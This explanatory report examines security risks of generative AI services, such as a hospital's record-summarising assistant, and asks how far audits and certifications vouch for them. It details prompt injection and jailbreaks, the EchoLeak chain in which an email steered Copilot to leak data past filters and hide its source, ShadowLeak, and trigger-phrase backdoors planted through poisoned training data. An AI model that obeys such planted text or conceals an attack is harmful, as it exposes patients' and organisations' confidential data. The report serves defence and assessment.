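# Security risks of generative AI services and whether third-party certification can vouch for them

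## What is a generative AI service, and what does it mean to certify one?

A generative AI service is a product that answers requests by running a generative model. The model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images or other data to produce new material of the same kind. People use the service through an app, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and other software uses it through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. Companies, hospitals and government offices buy these services and entrust confidential data to them. Most of these customers cannot inspect the service, so they ask the seller for a certificate or an auditor's report on its security.

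Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant to summarise patient records. The vendor that sells it wrote the app but has no model of its own. The app sends each request over an API to a model provider, a company that runs the model and sells access to it. The hospital has a contract with the vendor but not with the model provider.

### One request, step by step

Before a ward round, a doctor opens the app and asks for a summary of a patient's last admission. Before sending this request to the model, the app puts a system prompt in front of it, a standing set of instructions from the vendor to summarise hospital records, list allergies first and offer no diagnosis. The app also searches the hospital's record system for relevant documents, perhaps a discharge letter, some lab results and a scanned referral from a family doctor, and adds their text to the request. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented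 generation, or RAG.

The app sends the whole bundle over the API to the model provider, whose machines run the model and return a summary. The vendor may also have given the model tools, which are functions it can call, such as one that fetches another lab result or books a follow-up appointment. In that case, the model may return a request to use a tool instead of a summary. The app carries out the request and sends the result back for another round. A model that can act through tools is an agent. The app, and often the model provider, logs the inputs and outputs.

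Microsoft, which sells both models and finished apps, says that responsibility for security generally lies with whoever performs the task. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), assigns responsibility for each part separately. For the hospital's assistant, the assignments are roughly as follows.

| Part | In this assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
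| User input | The doctor's question | Hospital |
| App | The program that assembles the request and displays the summary | Vendor |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Vendor |
| Retrieved documents | Text from patient records | Vendor selects them; hospital decides which records the app may reach |
| Model and its built-in safety instructions | The program that writes the summary | Model provider |
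| Tools | Lab look-ups, bookings | Vendor builds them; hospital sets the rules for their use |
| Logs | Copies of requests and answers | Hospital sets how long to keep them; vendor and model provider hold them |

Responsibility is hardest to assign in the row for retrieved documents. CoSAI holds the developer of a finished app like this one responsible for them. But the hospital owns the record system, and people outside both the hospital and the vendor wrote much of the text in it, in referral letters, patients' messages and notes from other clinics.

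CoSAI analyses a similar incident. An attacker uses prompt injection, text that the model reads as data but follows as instructions, to bypass a chatbot's safeguards and extract personal details from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The operator of the computing platform is responsible for keeping its customers' processes apart. The app's developer should have set limits that kept the chatbot away from the personal details, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could reach. If the companies haven't agreed on this division of responsibility, CoSAI expects each to blame the next. CoSAI's framework is a proposal that leaves liability to contracts and regulators, so a hospital whose contract doesn't cover these points gains little from it.

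### How it differs from ordinary software

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software in code. If a booking system has to hide one ward's patients from another ward's nurses, a reviewer can read the code that does this. A generative AI model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits a set of examples. A reviewer will not find a line among those numbers that forbids revealing another patient's details. The vendor can write such a rule into the app around the model, and a reviewer can read that code, but people mostly have to test the model itself to find out how it will respond to a given text.

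Ordinary software can also keep commands and data apart. A programmer who queries a database can send the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no such boundary. The system prompt, the doctor's question and the referral letter all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a CV in which a job applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the application. A referral letter could likewise contain an instruction to leave out a drug allergy. David C suspects that language models will never get a complete fix like the one for databases.

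The third difference is that the model can change while the customer changes nothing. The model provider can replace or retrain the model behind the API, so that Monday's summaries come from a different model than Friday's did. All online software updates like this to some degree, but programmers can list their changes to ordinary code, whereas a retrained model may behave differently in ways nobody listed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the model, the software around it and its users' habits all change. This is their judgement, and they offer no measurement for it. A vendor can often slow changes to the model by asking the model provider for a fixed version.

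### The vocabulary of assurance

Assurance means giving people justified confidence in something they cannot examine. Its basic unit is the control, a measure or procedure that an organisation says it applies to reduce a risk. The hospital's vendor might say that a manager approves every employee's access to patient data, and that someone reviews who has access each quarter. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), which covers the platform where the nonprofit tests AI models, describes a quarterly review of this kind.

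An audit's scope is the systems, features, versions and period it covers. METR's audit covers the production platform but not developers' sandboxes, non-production accounts or the work of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. The auditor names Amazon and states that it did not evaluate Amazon's controls, an arrangement known as a carve-out. If the hospital's vendor carves out its model provider in the same way, the hospital can hold a clean report on a summarising assistant whose model the auditor did not examine.

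An outsider's conclusion is usually either a certification or an attestation. A certification is a body's statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. An attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on a claim that management has made about its own company, such as SOC 2, a report that many software buyers ask for. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the American accountants' institute AICPA, insists on the difference in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. A licensed accountant has to do the SOC 2 examination and sign it, at the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. SOC 2 examinations vary considerably in what they cover, so Pawlicki advises buyers to read the report and give no weight to a badge. The AICPA has a stake in the distinction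 because it keeps the work with accountants.

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines an attestation as any statement, based on a review, that someone has demonstrated that an object meets specified requirements, and a certification as an attestation by a third party. By those definitions, a SOC 2 opinion would arguably be a certification after all. The standard also notes that an attestation does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

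Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent to do its work. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone, so a vendor that advertises itself as "ISO certified" means that another body checked it against an ISO standard. The hospital should therefore ask which body that was and who, if anyone, accredited it. ISO recommends looking for accreditation, but it is not compulsory, and ISO accepts that a body without it may still be reputable.

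Auditors promise "reasonable assurance", which the Center for Audit Quality, a group that represents American audit firms, describes as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" (CAQ, 2022). The phrase doesn't correspond to a percentage. In QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026), on an ordinary software service for materials engineers, it applies to both the audit and the company's controls. The auditor gathered enough evidence to be reasonably sure of its opinion, which is that the controls gave reasonable assurance that QuesTek kept the security commitments it had set for itself. The auditor also warns that people can still make mistakes or get around controls, and that controls that worked during the audit period may stop working afterward.

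### Existence, operation and effectiveness

An auditor can check that a control exists, that it operated over a period, or that it achieves its purpose. NIST's official US definition, *Security Control Assessment*, covers all three checks. The assessor determines how far controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. In practice, the three checks require quite different work.

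Suppose the hospital's vendor promises to screen every retrieved document for hidden instructions before the model reads it. An auditor can confirm that the screen exists by reading the policy and looking at the configuration on one day. To confirm that it operated, the auditor samples documents from the past year, checks in the logs that each one went through the screen, and asks for proof that someone followed up the alerts. Neither check tests whether the screen catches hidden instructions, so a screen that stops only one in ten letters containing them could pass both. To test that, someone has to write referral letters with hidden instructions in them, vary the wording, send them through and count how many summaries come out wrong.

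METR's auditor gave an opinion on the design of its controls on a single date, 1 August 2025, and did not test their operation. QuesTek's auditor also tested how its controls operated over the twelve months to the end of February 2026. Both auditors found the controls "suitably designed", a professional judgment that they would serve their purpose if they ran. QuesTek's auditor concluded that they "operated effectively" by testing the controls the company had stated, not by attacking its systems.

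A security control can exist and operate yet show little sign of working. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, examines a control much older than any screen for AI, the training that UC San Diego Health gives its employees against phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link). Every employee had to take the training once a year. On average, 83.7% were up to date when a test email arrived, so an auditor could have confirmed that the control existed and, apart from a backlog of overdue staff, operated. The study followed 19,789 employees through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. Staff who had just finished the training clicked about as often as those who had finished it long before.

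That comparison would miss a benefit that never faded, because it compares recent training with old training. The researchers rely on earlier studies in which people's gains wore off within months.

The second test gives stronger evidence because the hospital assigned staff to groups at random. Employees who clicked on a fake email saw a training page, or only an error page if they were in the control group. Over the following months, the trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The wording of the email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients falling for the least successful one and 30.8% for the most successful. A hospital without an untrained group for comparison could have sent an email that was easier to spot the next month and recorded an improvement. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds.

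### Why customers want an outsider's word

UC San Diego Health could run that experiment because the staff and the email system were its own. The hospital that buys the summarising assistant sees a demonstration, a price and a page of security claims, but only the vendor knows how much testing it did and what the testing found. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it can make a market work badly. For example, one vendor might pay people to attack its product and then fix the flaws they find, while a competitor makes the same claims without that expense and charges less. The hospital cannot tell which product is more secure, so it buys the cheaper one, and the careful vendor has less reason to spend money on security.

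Brundage and colleagues see this risk, which they call adverse selection, in the market for the most advanced AI. They argue that credible audits would let buyers see quality and reward it, and that a single assessment could serve many customers, including those that employ no AI experts. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from the demand, but the hospital still lacks the knowledge it needs. Brundage and colleagues also hold that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. The hospital would therefore need evidence from the model provider, with which it has no contract.

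Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a third party is independent of the vendor and has no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is a first party, like the vendor itself. The hospital is a second party, as is anyone who tests the assistant on its behalf.

Can the hospital learn from a third party's certificate or report whether the assistant will withstand manipulation, keep patients' records private and block unauthorized users, or only that the vendor has certain procedures and follows them?

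## How can an outsider manipulate the model?

An outsider can manipulate a generative AI service while it runs, by getting text into the model's input, or beforehand, by tampering with the data and files that the model provider and vendor use to build it. To attack the hospital's assistant while it runs, someone only has to write a letter that the app later retrieves. Tampering with training data takes more preparation, and the hospital can hardly detect it.

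### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

A request is a single sequence of tokens, and a small program replaces each token with a number before the model processes it. The model uses the whole sequence of numbers to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The service picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. A sentence from the referral letter enters each calculation in the same form as a sentence from the vendor.

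Model providers put special tokens in front of the system prompt and the user's message to mark where each begins. They also train the model on many examples in which the right answer follows the system prompt and disregards a conflicting command later in the input. This gives the model an often strong tendency to favour the vendor's instructions. But the markers are just more tokens in the same input, and no separate component checks whether the person who wrote a sentence was authorised to give instructions.

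Microsoft (2025) explains, in an account of its own defences, that modern models are trained so that people can give them tasks in plain language. Customers pay for this ability, but attackers can exploit it by writing a task into an email or web page that the model reads.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the service. A member of the hospital's staff could ask the model to ignore the vendor's instructions and offer a diagnosis, or to print the system prompt, which the vendor may want to keep secret. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the service will process for somebody else, and needs no access to the service. Microsoft lists web pages, emails, shared documents and tool output as possible carriers, along with images, audio and video if the model accepts them. Attackers can hide the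 text from human readers, for instance in white letters on a white background, but unhidden instructions in a plain text file also work.

A jailbreak targets the model provider's rules. It is worded so that the model complies with a request the provider trained it to refuse, often by presenting the request as role-play. Writers don't always distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. Vanessa Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, written for Microsoft, uses "jailbreak" for direct prompt attacks in general. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives a well-known role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT as an example of prompt injection.

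Who the victim is matters more to a customer. People who jailbreak the hospital's assistant get something the provider wanted to withhold. An indirect injection makes the assistant act against the doctor using it, with the doctor's access to patient records.

Microsoft sorts the possible harm from indirect injection into stolen data and unintended actions. An assistant that can send mail could send phishing links to the user's colleagues, and the messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they came from the user's account. An assistant that can run commands could run ones the attacker chose. Many injections cause neither kind of harm, and Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security. Even so, indirect injection is among the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that outsiders report to the company.

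Some ordinary businesses plant such instructions too. Microsoft found 31 companies, in 14 industries, that had put them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one of these buttons opens an AI assistant with a prefilled request that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores the instruction in its memory, it may favor the company in later, unrelated conversations, and the user won't know why. The aim is closer to advertising than to theft, but the technique is the same, and free tools make it easy to copy.

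### EchoLeak: from an email to stolen data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files and chat history and passing what it finds to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sold security for AI applications, showed that one email from a stranger could make Copilot send confidential data out of the organisation, a flaw they called EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) gives the finders' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral, two academics who worked from that account, explain which safeguard failed at each step.

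The attack began with an email that looked like office correspondence. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained on examples to recognise injected instructions. The researchers worded their instructions as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let the email through.

Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. The researchers could not know what the employee would ask about, so they wrote a long email that mentioned many routine workplace subjects. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it when asked about various topics.

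When that happened, the request contained both the email and the organisation's internal documents. The email included instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information in the request and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Opening such an address sends the data to the attacker.

Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation. The employee still had to click such a link, so the researchers had the model produce an image instead, which the browser would load automatically. Copilot's web page allowed images only from a list of approved domains, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on the list that would fetch an outside address for anyone who requested it. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server, which received the data. The email also told the model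 never to refer to it, so the answer gave no hint of the attack's source.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, so customers had nothing to install. Neither company knew of any customer who had lost data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

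Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind on a major AI application. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", saw it as an extended variant of data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, since according to Ravia the earlier attacks either needed a user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could steal only limited data. Aim Labs was selling guardrails against this class of flaw. That is a reason to discount its superlatives, but not the technical steps, which Microsoft confirmed by fixing the flaw.

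EchoLeak is a problem for anyone who relies on certificates, because the attack worked even though the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved domains were all in place and running. An auditor who sampled the logs would probably have found them in order. Ravia adds that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no setting available to a customer's administrators could have stopped the attack.

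Willison calls the underlying pattern a "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send information out. The hospital's assistant meets the first two conditions by design. Whether it meets the third depends on details such as whether its answers can display images from the web. Microsoft points out that a tool can also leak one bit of information if an attacker can see whether it has run, so even a tool for booking appointments could slowly leak data.

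A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research function when users had connected it to their Gmail account. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent search for sensitive messages and send them to an outside address. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, the request to that address came from the service's machines, not the user's computer. A customer that monitors its own network closely could therefore see nothing.

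### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. Little is public about how they used the tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* summarises the initial report that Binance published on 3 November. According to that report, the attackers posed as recruiters and got an engineer to download a malicious coding assignment onto a work computer. On 20 October they used the AI tool through that computer to compromise the machines of two colleagues, one of which held a credential for deploying software. Nine days later they used the credential to run the script that launched the theft. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives the same sequence.

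The report does not explain what the attackers did with the tool. They may have fed it text that redirected it, which would be prompt injection. Or they may have used it as the engineer would have, with the access it already had to other people's machines, in which case the fault would lie in permissions and stolen access. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with both explanations. Ori Segal, whose company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's own AI was the only new element and that no other step required a model (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Binance has hired outside security firms to audit its systems but, as of early December, had not said when they would finish, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion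 October Hack* (2026). Until they do, the theft is evidence that an internal AI tool can help an intruder spread, but it does not show whether prompt injection was involved.

### Why the NCSC expects no complete fix

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its position in December 2025 in a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warns security professionals who know an older attack, SQL injection, not to assume that the same fix will work for prompt injection. In SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and a badly written program passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands separate from user text, but language models lack this separation.

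The usual remedies include detecting attacks, marking outside text as data and training the model to prioritise instructions. David C sees these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The post instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so an organisation can make attacks less likely and limit their damage but can't eliminate the risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may not suit a language model.

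David C bases this argument on how current models work and presents it as a good chance, not a certainty. A future design might handle instructions differently from data internally. Microsoft, a large seller, agrees with the practical conclusion and advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to build systems that contain it.

David C also warns that a wave of break-ins like the one caused by SQL injection could follow now that companies are adding generative AI to most of their applications. SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites whose builders had done little about the risk. Better defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins. The comparison may be too hopeful, because the recovery from SQL injection depended on a complete fix that, by the post's reasoning, language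 models will probably never get.

### What each defence can promise

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. A hospital would prefer deterministic defences, but they exist for only some attacks.

Training a model to resist injected instructions makes it less likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it won't. The provider adds such instructions to the training examples and rewards answers that ignore them. Vendors can also mark outside text more clearly. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, has three versions. One puts random markers before and after the outside text, another puts a special character between all its words, and the third rewrites the text in a simple code that the model can decode. The system prompt then includes an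 instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. Spotlighting makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the model can still obey injected instructions, and the quality of its work sometimes drops.

Filters look for injected instructions before the instructions can influence the output. Microsoft's current filter, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages and updated regularly. Microsoft's researchers have also built a detector that examines the model's internal activity instead of the text. EchoLeak got past an earlier text classifier. Ravia explains that such classifiers struggle because injections can be on any subject and in any tone or language, and good collections of real examples are scarce. To gather more examples, Microsoft ran a public contest in which over 800 people attacked a set of defences, submitting more than 370,000 prompts.

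Medical letters would be hard for any filter to screen because they are full of legitimate instructions to a human reader, such as to stop a drug, repeat a test or call the family. The EchoLeak email was also written as if its instructions were meant for a human reader, and a filter strict enough to stop it would hold back real letters too. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and warns buyers against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. However, attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a vendor that logs failed tool calls may catch them before one succeeds.

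Limited permissions protect the customer even when an injection succeeds, because a model cannot leak other patients' records if it cannot open them. Microsoft's customers, for example, can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them. David C recommends assuming that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and designing for that worst case. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another programmer that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

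Applied strictly, the rule would keep the hospital's assistant from writing useful summaries, because these combine a stranger's letter with the patient's confidential record, which the stranger has no right to see. The hospital and the vendor could still limit each request to a single patient and remove every way of sending data out while the model works on letters. Reddy and Gujral propose strictly separating outside emails from internal documents, but they acknowledge a similar drawback, that Copilot might then leave out relevant information.

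Rules in code protect only against the attacks their developers anticipated. Copilot's link filter and its list of approved image sources were meant to stop data from leaving, regardless of what the model wrote. The researchers got around the filter with an unusual notation and around the list with an approved service that relayed requests. Microsoft says it now responds to each report by looking for variants of the same technique. This should narrow such gaps, but nobody can show that the search is complete.

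Some systems require a person to approve the model's output before it takes effect. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft considers this very effective against both data theft and unintended actions, but concedes that it makes the product less convenient. Approval can't prevent effects that occur before the user has a chance to decide. In EchoLeak, the data leaked as soon as the answer appeared on the screen. Reviewers may also miss omissions. For example, a doctor may see nothing wrong with a summary that leaves out a drug allergy.

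The strongest guarantees come from designs that keep untrusted text away from the decisions. CaMeL, an early example by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two models. David C cites it as one of the first major publications on the approach. Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to book the follow-up that a discharge letter recommends. One model receives only the doctor's request and writes a short program to find the letter, extract the date and book an appointment for that date. The other model extracts the date from the letter but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against rules that people wrote in advance. A hidden instruction in the letter cannot add a step, because the program was complete before any model processed the letter.

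The guarantee covers actions and the movement of data but not the content that the second model produces, so a hostile letter could still introduce a false date or distort a summary. That is a large gap for an assistant that mainly produces summaries. The design also works best for tasks that a model can plan before any information is extracted from the documents, and someone has to write and maintain the rules. Microsoft's researchers have built FIDES, a system based on related principles, and have helped compile a set of such designs. Microsoft describes these as deterministic in specific scenarios, but a vendor's marketing could easily omit that limit.

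### Flaws that attackers plant in the training data

Data poisoning means planting training data that gives the model a flaw. Researchers have mostly studied backdoors, which are flaws that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An assessor who doesn't know the trigger can therefore run thousands of tests without finding the backdoor.

Model providers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need to supply more as models grew, eventually an impractical amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company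 Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which linked a trigger phrase to gibberish, through each training set. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, which made 72 models. To test whether a model had learned the link, they compared the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so it is higher for random text than for coherent prose. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

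The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was much the same. The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

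This result differs from an attack on a commercial service in several ways. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose it largely because they could measure it without extra training. Models of 13 billion parameters are small compared with the leading commercial ones. The researchers also put the documents into the training sets themselves, whereas an attacker would have to publish enough of them for 250 to remain after the provider selected and cleaned its data. When the researchers continued training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. At the sizes they tested, however, they did refute the idea that a larger training set dilutes the poison enough to make it harmless.

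Adding clean training data can even make matters worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), by Clarke and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model, instructed to answer in German, continued lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A "student" model trained only on a few thousand of these lists still answered in English. The researchers then added clean lists, which the same teacher had produced for users with other names, without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German whenever the user's message contained the name Michael, and in English for other names.

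The contrast probably caused the effect, since the name separates one sort of list from the other only in the mixture. Anyone who checked the training data would have found lists of numbers and no German. Answering in German is harmless and the models were small, so the experiment leaves open whether an attacker could plant something dangerous this way. But it does undermine a natural precaution. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on outside data might test a suspicious batch on its own, see no effect and conclude that the batch is safe to add to the rest.

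### Tampered weights and software

An attacker who can reach the finished model does not need to poison its training data. A model's weights, which are most of the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in files, and anyone who can alter or replace those files can change how the model behaves. Reading the numbers would not reveal the change. A company that downloads a model can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the publisher lists. A match shows that nobody altered the file during the download, but not that the publisher's own model is clean. The hospital's vendor uses the model over an API and never handles the weights, so it has to trust the model provider on both points.

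The app around the model also relies on code packages that other people write and maintain, known as dependencies. If someone slips malicious code into one of them, that code runs with the app's access to records and passwords. Developers' tools carry the same risk, as happened earlier in the Binance case. In June 2026 an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install software on Apple computers. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then, Infosecurity Magazine reports, the attackers had learned the engineer's job and who the engineer's colleagues were. In October, with the help of the AI tool, they took over the same engineer's machine and found the credential they needed.

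## How does customers' data leak from a generative AI service?

Prompt injection can make an assistant send patient records to an attacker, but customers' data also leaks without planted text, and sometimes without an attacker. The simplest leaks begin with the copies of each request that the vendor and the model provider keep.

### What the model provider keeps and trains on

Contract terms set how long the model provider keeps a doctor's request and whether the provider may train a model on it. These terms restrict the provider much more when the customer is a business than when the customer is a consumer. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opted in. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* rules out training without the customer's permission, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* contains a similar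 commitment.

OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete API requests and answers within 30 days. Until then, OpenAI keeps them in logs that help it enforce its usage policies. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company can keep a conversation for up to two years if its classifiers flag a breach of its usage policy, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. If a user rates an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years.

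Customers with sensitive data can apply for zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither the request nor the answer after returning the answer. A vendor can lose this protection without noticing, because Anthropic enables it separately for each customer organisation and it does not cover features that need storage, such as uploaded files, batch jobs and code execution. The API generally still accepts requests that use these features, and their data then falls under each feature's ordinary retention rules. For American patient records, Anthropic offers a separate arrangement under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This arrangement permits storage, with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and the API rejects most requests that use features outside the agreement.

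Whether a provider stores requests can also depend on the model. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has kept requests to its most capable models for 30 days, even for most customers with zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Employees cannot read the conversations by default, and a log records each time an approved reviewer opens one. Some eligible customers can avoid the requirement by holding the safety data in their own storage. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular models after written notice. So if the hospital's vendor moves to a stronger model, it may have to turn retention on, and last year's assurance that nobody stores the requests would no longer hold.

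Consumer accounts work differently. In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*). It keeps the chats for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. Anthropic presents this as a choice, while *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because users previously had to enable training and now have to disable it. Google lets users of its Gemini app turn off the Keep Activity setting, but under its May 2026 notice, human reviewers may still help process their chats for safety. Under the March 2025 version, Google kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

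### How a court order overrode deletion

Promises to delete data have an exception for legal duties, and that exception can be broad. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to find out whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

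According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had stored none of their data to preserve.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still holds data from April to September 2025, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open this data and that, for now, it will not give the data to the plaintiffs.

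The plaintiffs did win access to other conversations. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but wanted to produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works (Lee, *OpenAI loses privacy gambit*, 2026). In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs. OpenAI denied in August that it had broken the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The court had still not ruled on the main copyright question in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

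### What a model memorises

Sending a request to a model does not change the model's weights. Another customer can extract the request from the model only if someone later uses it as training data.

Training makes the model more likely to produce the next token of each passage in the data. If a passage occurs many times, or is very distinctive, the model may learn to continue it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. An attacker typically extracts such text by giving the model an opening and letting it continue, or by generating a lot of text and looking for passages to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

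Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated hundreds of thousands of samples, selected 1,800 that seemed likely to contain memorised text, and confirmed that 604 did. Some included people's names and contact details. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct examples for about $200. OpenAI later restricted such requests, but blocking them does not remove the passages from the model's weights.

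More recent commercial models still reproduce long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all of which had safeguards, and scored how much of a book each model reproduced nearly word for word in long matching blocks. In the most extreme cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost entire books after a jailbreak, with a score of 95.8% for one of them. Newer models have since replaced all four.

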